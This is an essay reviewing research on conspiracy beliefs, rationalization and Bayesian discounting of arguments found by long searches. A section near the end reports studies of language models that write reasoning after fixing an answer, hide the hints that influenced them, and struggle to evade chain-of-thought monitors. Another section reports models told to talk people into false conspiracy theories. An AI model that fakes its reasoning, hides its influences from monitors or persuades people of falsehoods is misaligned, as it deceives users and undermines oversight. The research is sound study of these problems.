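People who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, and *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* cites studies in which this held even for theories that contradict each other. Someone who judged each theory by its arguments should be less likely to believe one after accepting the other. One explanation is that both theories support a more general belief that the authorities are lying.

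Mercier's argument also implies that a theory can spread without fooling most of the people who repeat it, so its popularity is only limited evidence about human judgment. But if people hold such beliefs mainly out of loyalty or for entertainment, facts should do little to change them, a prediction researchers can test by arguing with believers.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the AI, which tried to change their minds by answering their particular evidence, while others discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations about the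 theory reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The mistakes therefore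 don't seem to have created the effect.

Facts seem to be the main reason conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the conversation in a study of 1,297 people, and the effect remained after most of the changes. In another study, which Dolan (2025) describes in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the effect did not depend on whether people saw the AI as a machine or a person.

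The method works less well when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both experiments, with 472 and 1,042 participants, talking to the AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. A list of the known facts lowered it much less. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

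Later effects were mixed. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt on Trump were less inclined to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt two months later. But about a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on participants' beliefs about a church shooting that had happened in the meantime.

Beliefs tied to political loyalty also changed. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to an AI made them less confident of this, and appealing to their values worked no better than giving them information. The strongest believers changed most, though people who give extreme answers at first tend to give more moderate ones later anyway. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election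 Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information produced lasting change.

Loyalty therefore can't fully explain these beliefs, but it may explain part of them, since the believers in the 2024 study kept about four fifths of their belief on average. The participants had also agreed to take a survey and talk to a chatbot in private, where changing sides wouldn't hurt their standing with friends.

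### Talking people into them

If facts alone changed these beliefs, an AI arguing for a false theory should be at a disadvantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly told the AI to argue for it or against it. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100:

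| AI model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not given separately |

In the first two experiments, arguing for a theory worked about as well as arguing against it, and participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. However, large shifts in the first experiment were more often towards the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points away from a theory and only 7% moving that far towards one.

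Requiring the AI to use accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds, partly because the AI often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded people by choosing true but misleading facts. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them.

The results support Mercier's claim that people respond to reasons and aren't stubbornly attached to their beliefs, but they support the other half of his case less well. People couldn't tell during a short conversation which of the facts were real, so their willingness to listen made them persuadable in either direction. They were worse at checking claims than at weighing them. Exploiting this weakness doesn't require years of cultural selection, because the AI did it in one conversation without testing any arguments beforehand.

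The effect was also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside a laboratory, few people are corrected so quickly and completely. The experiment also couldn't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, and people who were firmly sceptical at the start might have been harder to persuade.

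People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, they raised private belief in it by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in support rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance.

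This matters for cultural selection because a theory spreads only when people pass it on. If people are more reluctant to share a doubtful claim than to believe it, many convincing falsehoods will stop with the person they convinced. But the participants only said what they would share, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues counted actual retweets. A small minority who enjoy sharing surprising stories could also keep a theory circulating even if most believers stay silent.

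## Rationalization as a search run on oneself

A person can find a convincing falsehood alone, by both searching for arguments and judging them. For example, someone who wants to accept a job in another city can think of reasons to go, drop the weak ones, and stop once the rest seem good enough.

Rationalization means looking for reasons for a conclusion one already holds or wants, and treating them as one's grounds for believing it. A liar may search just as hard for a good story, but he doesn't come to believe it. A wishful thinker believes what she would like to be true without looking for reasons. An honest scientist defending a theory is harder to tell apart from a rationalizer, because she also looks for arguments for a fixed conclusion. But she remembers the arguments that failed and becomes less confident if the best case she can find is poor, while a rationalizer forgets the failures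 and stays confident.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. She concluded from earlier experiments that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. On this account, they have to search for an argument that meets their own standards, and the more arguments they try, the more likely they are to find one.

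### Stopping at a welcome answer

Someone who reads every piece of evidence fairly can still mislead herself if she stops searching after a welcome result and keeps going after an unwelcome one.

A man takes a home test for an illness that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not he is ill. He plans to accept a healthy result at once but to test again after a bad one. If he is ill and tests only once, his chance of a false all-clear is 20%. If he allows himself up to three tests, it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

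| Most tests he will take | Ends with a healthy result if healthy | Ends with a healthy result if ill | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 |

Every test is genuine, and checking an alarming result is sensible. The man goes wrong by treating the last result as if it were the only one.

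The same stopping rule would do no harm if he counted all the results. Say he starts out thinking health and illness equally likely. Each healthy result multiplies the odds that he is healthy by 4 and each bad result divides them by 4, so one of each puts him back at 50%. He plans to stop when healthy results outnumber bad ones by one, at which point he will be 80% sure that he is healthy.

If he is healthy, he will eventually reach his target. If he is ill, let *q* be his chance of ever reaching it. He succeeds on the first test with probability 0.2. Otherwise he falls one behind and has to gain one twice, so *q* = 0.2 + 0.8*q*². The solution that applies is *q* = 1/4. Reaching his target therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is what 80% confidence requires.

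Arguments are much harder to count than test results. Once people have answered an objection, it no longer feels like evidence to them, and few remember how many reasons they considered and dropped.

*Motivated Skepticism*, a 1992 paper by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, tested for selective stopping. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the work. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. It never did, because it was ordinary paper. People who had heard that an unchanged strip meant they were ill waited about half a minute longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than people who had heard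 that it meant they were well.

In another experiment, people turned over cards to judge a student's intelligence. According to Decision Science News, people who liked him kept turning over cards to find something nice to say, but people who didn't like him soon gave up.

The saliva result can be explained without rationalization. Suppose people thought that only 5% of them had the deficiency and that the test was right 80% of the time. A bad result would then mean a 17% chance of having the deficiency, which is worth checking, while a good result would mean a chance of about 1%. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied a similar pattern, in which people scrutinize arguments more closely when they contradict existing beliefs, so people may check more because they are surprised as well as because they are disappointed. Surprise explains the card experiment less well, since liking a student is a poor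 reason to expect him to be clever.

### People who receive a side by chance

Researchers can rule out many innocent explanations by assigning sides at random. A random assignment is not evidence of which side is right, so any average difference in belief between the two sides must come from having a side.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of such experiments built on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and tried to agree on a settlement. They also guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and were rewarded for accuracy. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the earlier experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged almost twice the drivers'.

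People also disagree about what is fair. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1979 study in which participants decided how much someone should be paid for ten hours of work when another worker had earned $25 for seven. They said $35.24 if they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 if someone else had.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment that tested whether the bias enters during reading. Some students learned their role before they read the evidence, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. This difference fits a biased search better than wishful thinking, because the students who learned their roles late wanted to win just as much but had read the evidence before they had a side.

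In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found smaller effects. The effect on judgments of a fair settlement fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.65, and the effect on guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 to 0.39. Fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles early, as before, but the difference was so small that a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. That seems fair for the biased judgments but generous for the claim that these biases prevent settlements.

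Lawyers often have to advise a client soon after taking a case, and the bias appears quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court. More than 50% of the students assigned to the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the defendant. In most of the classes, students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding some students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

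Spamann avoids calling this motivated reasoning, because such biases persist after people give up the role and have no reason to favour its side. A student who has spent half an hour collecting arguments for the government simply has more of them in mind. Rationalization can therefore continue after a person stops wanting the conclusion to be true.

The largest test outside a laboratory used people who argue for sport. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and assigned each team a side at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and could win money by giving accurate probabilities for relevant facts and for their side's success in the other rooms. They also divided money between a neutral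 charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows how far apart the two sides were:

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help one side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that a side will win in other rooms (online competitions) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Gift to a charity that favours one side, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps, not distinguishable from zero | 0.2 steps |

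Hearing the other side for an hour didn't reliably close the gaps, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. The judges, who had no side, predicted the bias in beliefs and confidence fairly well, so the debating community seems to have the bias despite knowing about it.

Schwardmann and colleagues also asked debaters how many arguments they had thought of. On average, they had almost one more for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Biased collection therefore explains only part of each gap. Debaters may also have given too much weight to the arguments for their own side, which counting arguments can't measure.

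The effects in these competitions averaged about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies. Journals may have preferred striking results, and laboratory researchers may have picked topics likely to produce them.

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone changed their beliefs about that person's character and guilt. This happened even when they could earn money for accurate beliefs, and also among professional lawyers.

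A much older experiment has held up less well. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Students paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher on an eleven-point scale than students who told no such story, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that the students paid $1 had little reason to lie, so they felt uncomfortable and changed their opinion to match what they had said.

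In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues tested this idea with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories by asking some of them to write essays against their own views. Writers who felt free to refuse changed their minds no more than those who felt they had no choice, though the idea predicts that they would. Both groups did move towards the position they had defended, compared with people who wrote about a neutral topic. The replication casts doubt on discomfort as the cause but leaves open the simpler possibility that people persuade themselves by composing arguments.

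### Reasons for choices people never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers then handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they often gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. This effect, called choice blindness, is weaker for moral opinions, where people noticed 33% to 50% of the changes.

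Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people who rate AI outputs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers, and for four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object to 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an answer explaining why the planet Venus is associated with Lucifer. When shown a worse answer that called Lucifer himself a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

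The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written explanation said so, and a paid worker who suspected a fault in the website might have carried on without saying so. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them afterwards without having objected to any. Some explanations also fitted the answer the person had really chosen. A 2025 study of pupil size, which Wu cites, also suggests that some people notice a swap without mentioning it.

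Still, some invented reasons seem to become real ones. In other experiments Wu cites, people's later choices shifted towards faces they wrongly thought they had picked, and secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey changed how they intended to vote.

### Whether intelligence helps

A clever person can think of more arguments, which makes her search larger, but she can also spot more of the bad ones. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

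In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported the best-known evidence that cleverness makes rationalization worse. They gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results. In one version, of the patients who used a skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users improved less often, 75% of the time compared with 84% for the others, but many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works.

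People who were good with numbers solved this version more often. When the same figures described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did much better if the right answer suited their politics, and the political gap was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers. Kahan attributes this to selective stopping, in which numerate people accepted a first impression they liked, but did the arithmetic and found the mistake when they disliked it.

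Later studies haven't supported the claim about ability. Emil Persson and colleagues did not find the effect in a preregistered replication in 2021. Two years later, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand published *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. Numerate people don't seem to be more biased than others, though these studies don't show that they are unbiased.

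The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis argued in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2017) that professional philosophers probably rationalize a great deal too. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. Despite the philosophers' training, the order affected both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. Philosophers normally use verdicts on cases to choose a principle, but the order of the cases is irrelevant to which principle is true.

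The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating as among the rest, but the gap in confidence was about the same. Schwardmann and colleagues did not assign experience at random, so better-informed people may have stayed in debating longer. A well-read person may already know the relevant facts, but she has no comparable way to know how strong her case is.

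### What a biased search might be good for

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. If so, it makes sense for each person to search for arguments for her own side and leave the objections to her opponents, as lawyers do. The group can still reach the truth if its members judge one another's arguments more strictly than their own.

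People seem to judge an argument better when they think someone else made it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues had people write arguments for their answers to logic problems, then showed each person one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected the argument more than half the time, and more often when it supported a wrong answer than a right one.

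Groups can also do far better than individuals. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, compared with 75% of small groups. But the study included only 20 groups, and people can recognize the puzzle's correct answer once someone explains it, which a group arguing about a defendant's motives can't do.

The debating results are weak evidence against Mercier and Sperber's theory. An hour of argument left the two sides about as far apart as before, but competitors have no reason to concede. The theory predicts more benefit for listeners, whose beliefs the researchers did not track in this way. A more serious limit is that the members of a group have to disagree at the start. Ten friends who all want the same conclusion will search for arguments as one person would, only finding more of them, and will raise few objections.

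Cushman defends rationalization for a different reason in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Much behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain useful information that people have never put into words. Someone who always avoids a certain street may conclude that it is dangerous. She invents the reason, but the habit may come from real experience, and a belief about danger can guide decisions that the habit doesn't cover.

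Her habit of avoiding a street is evidence of danger only if she is more likely to avoid dangerous streets than safe ones. If she has come to avoid 60% of dangerous streets and 10% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 6 in favour of danger. If she avoids the street only because a friend lives on another route, the ratio is 1. Even when the ratio is 6, her habit is evidence that something is wrong with the street, but little evidence of whether the problem is traffic or thieves. She also counts the same evidence twice if she treats the reasons she has invented as further support.

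Random assignment removes the information Cushman has in mind. A debater's side came from a draw and the swapped photograph came from the experimenter, so neither could reveal anything the person already knew, yet people still adopted reasons for both. These experiments can't measure how often ordinary habits contain good information, but they show that people fail to check whether a particular action contains any.

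### Reasoning after the answer in AI models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the work of someone who hasn't decided yet. Researchers can test whether the answer was already fixed by rerunning a model with one detail changed, or by tracing part of its computation.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a clear case of a model working backwards from an answer. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It worked out that a cosine of 0.8 would give the user's answer, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated it. The tracing method shows only part of the model's computation, and it worked on a limited range of examples.

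In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same thing on a larger scale. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two reversed. If a model answers yes both times, one answer must be wrong, and some models did this systematically while giving a plausible argument each time. The researchers counted such after-the-fact reasoning in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

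A model with a low rate on these questions may still not reveal what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Wu also gave fifteen language models a version of the choice-blindness test. Each model compared two answers and explained its preference, and the next message thanked it for preferring the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this false statement, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Models sometimes rejected it because they could reread their earlier explanation. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This was an extreme case, and only four of the fifteen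 models became significantly easier to fool.

Written reasoning can't be a rationalization if the model needs it to find the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Rationalization is therefore most likely on questions a model can answer immediately, including those where the user has already suggested an answer.

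## How much to discount a conclusion found by a long search

Unlike a rationalizer, someone who keeps track of her failed arguments can calculate how far a successful one should change her mind.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each argument for a claim independently has a 30% chance of convincing a certain judge if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false.

### The same success after different searches

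If the arguer makes one attempt and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6. A judge who began at 50% should move to 86%.

Now suppose he makes fifty attempts, and the judge learns only that at least one succeeded. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.70^50, or about 2 in 100 million, if the claim is true. It is 0.95^50, or 0.077, if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio for at least one success is therefore

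(1 − 0.00000002)/(1 − 0.077) = 1.08

If she watches the attempts one by one and the first success comes on the seventh, she has seen six failures followed by a success:

(0.70^6 × 0.30)/(0.95^6 × 0.05) = 0.0353/0.0368 = 0.96

Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Six failures multiply them by 0.16, which slightly more than cancels the factor of 6 from the success. If the first success comes on the tenth attempt, the odds end up at 0.38 times their starting value, and if it comes on the twentieth, at about 1/55 of it.

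Finally, suppose she learns that exactly three of the fifty attempts succeeded. The three successes could have come in 19,600 different orders, but that number is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels:

(0.30/0.05)^3 × (0.70/0.95)^47 = 216 × 0.00000058 = 0.00013

Finding three convincing arguments favours the claim being false by about 8,000 to 1, because she should expect about fifteen if it is true and two or three if it is false. She would need at least eight for the result to favour the claim.

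| What the judge knows | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which succeeded | 6 | 86% |
| At least one success in fifty | 1.08 | 52% |
| First success on the seventh attempt | 0.96 | 49% |
| Exactly three successes in fifty | 0.00013 | 0.01% |

However long the search, an arguer is more likely to find at least one successful argument if the claim is true than if it is false. Knowing that he searched for a long time can therefore remove nearly all the support his success gives the claim, but the result can become evidence against the claim only if we also know about his failures.

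The same is true when arguments vary in strength instead of simply succeeding or failing. In an earlier example, arguments had a merit of 1 for a true conclusion and 0 for a false one, and the judge's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An argument that scores 3.5 favours truth by 20 to 1 if it is the only one tried. If it is the best of a thousand, the other 999 all scored lower, which has a probability of 0.2% if the conclusion is true and 79% if it is false. The same argument is then evidence against the conclusion, by 20 to 1.

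### Hidden failures and related attempts

An audience rarely knows how many failed arguments a persuader tried before the one he presents. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites work by the economists Grossman and Milgrom on drawing sceptical conclusions from silence. A seller with a good inspection report on a car will show it, so a buyer should suspect the worst of a seller who shows nothing. This inference works because the seller could have produced the report. A persuader can rarely prove that he tried only one argument, so the audience learns less from his silence about how many he tried.

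She can average over the possibilities instead. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to have tried one argument or fifty, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that he has a convincing argument is then 65% if the claim is true and 49% if it is false, a ratio of 1.3. That ratio is much closer to the 1.08 for fifty attempts than to the ratio of 6 for one attempt, because long searches produce most of the convincing arguments for false claims.

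A reader should be more suspicious of a conclusion when it is easy to make many attempts at supporting it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a persuader whose audience can't verify how much data he had or whether he left some out. His best strategy is roughly to claim a state of affairs, possibly better than the real one, and select data that look like what that state would produce. More data give him more to select from, so he may collect far more than he would need just to learn the truth.

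The calculation changes considerably when attempts depend on each other. Fifty attempts might be only five ideas, each worded in ten ways that succeed or fail together. The ratio for at least one success is then (1 − 0.70^5)/(1 − 0.95^5) = 3.7, instead of 1.08 for fifty independent attempts. If all fifty fail, the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were, whereas fifty independent failures would divide them by about four million. If only one idea works, the arguer has ten convincing arguments and forty failures, which would have a ratio of 300 if they were independent. They should be counted as one success and four failures, which have a ratio of 1.8.

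An arguer who learns from his failures creates another kind of dependence between attempts. If he discovers the judge's weaknesses, his success rate for false claims might rise from 5% to 25% while his rate for true ones stays at 30%. His next success would then be only 1.2 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one.

### Corrections for multiple tests

Statisticians face the same problem when researchers run many tests. At the usual 5% threshold, fifty independent tests of ineffective treatments have a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, in this case to 0.1%, which brings the overall risk down to just under 5%.

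The correction requires a stronger result rather than discounting a weak one. If the test scores are normally distributed, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting a real effect from 30% to 2.4% per test. Over fifty tests, at least one will pass 71% of the time if the effect is real and 4.9% of the time if it isn't. A success that survives the correction is therefore about 14 times as likely if the effect is real, which makes it better evidence than a success in a single test at the ordinary threshold.

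A researcher who is required to report more results can still mislead if he chooses which ones. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers someone who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes the favourable results. Even if he has to publish half of all his results, he can make a worthless algorithm look better than its rivals. With twenty datasets and normally distributed errors, the combined result from the best ten would on average be about 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is past the usual threshold for significance. With more datasets, the false result would look even stronger.

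According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), the predominant Bayesian view until recent years was that selection requires no correction. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's argument that Bayesian conclusions are "already fully conditioned on the data", so it doesn't matter whether someone chose the question before or after seeing the results. But it also describes work by Mandel and Rinott showing that selection does matter if all the experiments share one unknown success rate, though not if each has its own.

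Searching for arguments can fit either case. Suppose someone tries one argument for each of fifty unrelated claims and shows the judge one that succeeded. The ratio is still 6, because the other arguments concern other claims. If he tries fifty arguments for one claim, they all bear on the same unknown fact, and the ratio falls to 1.08. Dawid's principle still holds for an arguer who remembers all fifty results, but a judge who sees only the successful argument doesn't have all the data.

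### Where the numbers come from

These calculations require success rates that people usually have to guess. Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this problem for Bayesian corrections in general. Corrections such as shrinkage need a prior, which is an estimate, made before looking at the new evidence, of how the true values vary. Smith argued that when people understand their uncertainty poorly, they often can't defend any particular prior. One of his examples was GiveWell's estimate of the benefit of treating children for parasitic worms where infections are light. GiveWell had to extrapolate from a study in a place with far heavier infections, and Smith doubted that anyone could do this reliably.

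Searching with a bad prior can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a woman has 31 coins and wants the one most likely to land heads. She knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. The other thirty are fair, but she doesn't know this and treats every possible rate of heads as equally likely. She tosses each of the thirty three times and estimates its rate of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). A coin that lands heads all three times gets an estimate of 80%, so she prefers it to the 70% coin. She therefore picks the 70% coin only if none of the fair coins lands heads all three times, which has a probability of (7/8)^30, or 1.8%. Picking at random would find it 3.2% of the time.

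One reply is that her prior was wrong, since most coins are close to fair and she could have known that. Critics of Smith's argument also pointed out that a prior that is hard to defend may be equally hard to attack, and that every method depends on some unproved assumption. Smith suggested favouring options that look good under several different models, but this has the same problem, because an option chosen this way will probably look good under some of them by luck. He acknowledged that he had no complete solution.

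Both sides have a point. Numbers make an assumption visible, but they don't make it reliable. A sensible compromise is to try several sets of numbers and keep only the conclusions that don't depend on the choice:

| Chance of convincing if true, if false | Ratio for one success in one attempt | Ratio for at least one in fifty | First success counts against the claim from | Odds against the claim from three in fifty |
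|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 5% | 6 | 1.08 | 7th attempt | 8,000 to 1 |
| 50%, 5% | 10 | 1.08 | 5th attempt | 13 billion to 1 |
| 30%, 1% | 30 | 2.5 | 11th attempt | 440 to 1 |
| 10%, 5% | 2 | 1.08 | 14th attempt | 1.6 to 1 |

A long hidden search removes most of the support in every row, and three successes in fifty always count against the claim. But the strength of that evidence varies so much that the figure of 8,000 to 1 is not a reliable estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the arguer is so bad at arguing that even his arguments for true claims convince only 5% of the time. Three successes in fifty would then favour falsehood by only about 10 to 1.

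### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the essay about persuasive books on ancient history, Scott Alexander argues that most people would be worse off if they learned to accept the conclusion of any argument they couldn't find a flaw in, because any politician or swindler who argued better than they did could talk them into anything. He was replying to a friend who thought people should learn to do this. People often say the same, or at least that failing to find a flaw should make someone less sure the conclusion is false. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

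The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), gives a more general defence. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has understood it and spent a reasonable time on it, but still finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. By Bayes' rule,

P(misleading | apparently flawless) = P(apparently flawless | misleading) × P(misleading)/P(apparently flawless)

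A reader learns little from finding no flaw in an argument if she would probably have found none even if it were misleading. Fantl compares this to a coin landing heads once, which is hardly evidence that the coin is weighted.

Suppose a novice and an expert are each 99% sure that psychic powers don't exist, and both read a statistical argument that they do. Each would find 70% of sound arguments flawless, but the novice would also find 60% of misleading ones flawless, compared with 2% for the expert. If neither can find a flaw in this argument, the novice should still be 98.8% sure that it is misleading, while the expert should be only 74% sure. Fantl concludes that a lack of expertise can help someone keep knowledge that an expert would lose.

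The novice has less reason to give up her belief because her ignorance makes her failure to find a flaw in the argument less informative. Her ignorance doesn't make the belief any more likely to be true. If she learned that experts couldn't find a flaw either, that would be much stronger evidence for the argument, and she should reconsider her belief.

Fantl also discusses whether a novice should respond to the argument itself as well as to her impression of it. He uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns he has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. He should become much less confident in his answer, even if he is one of the 20% the drug doesn't affect and his reasoning was correct. Similarly, a novice who knows she can't judge statistical arguments shouldn't rely on how well one seems to work.

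If the novice distrusts her judgment of the opposing argument because people make mistakes, she may have to distrust her judgment of her own side's arguments for the same reason. Fantl answers that people judge some kinds of evidence better than others. The novice may keep her belief if it rests on evidence she can assess well, but not if it rests on a second statistical argument she understands no better. He adds that finding a flaw in an argument is also weak evidence against it, because confirmation bias leads people to find flaws even in sound arguments they dislike.

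Even a reader who is competent to assess the argument has another defence. A valid argument shows only that she can't consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. If she is surer that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true, she can reasonably conclude that at least one premise is false, even if she doesn't know which. Philosophers call such replies "Moorean", after G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than of any sceptic's premises.

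In the summaries of his philosophical essays on *Online Papers*, Thomas Kelly defends Moorean replies against the charge of dogmatism. He also proposes that following an argument where it leads requires "a kind of modalized reasonableness". Roughly, a person's beliefs should be reasonable in both her actual circumstances and others, so that different evidence would have led her to a different view. On this reading, she can reject an apparently flawless argument and still be following the evidence, as long as better evidence would change her mind.

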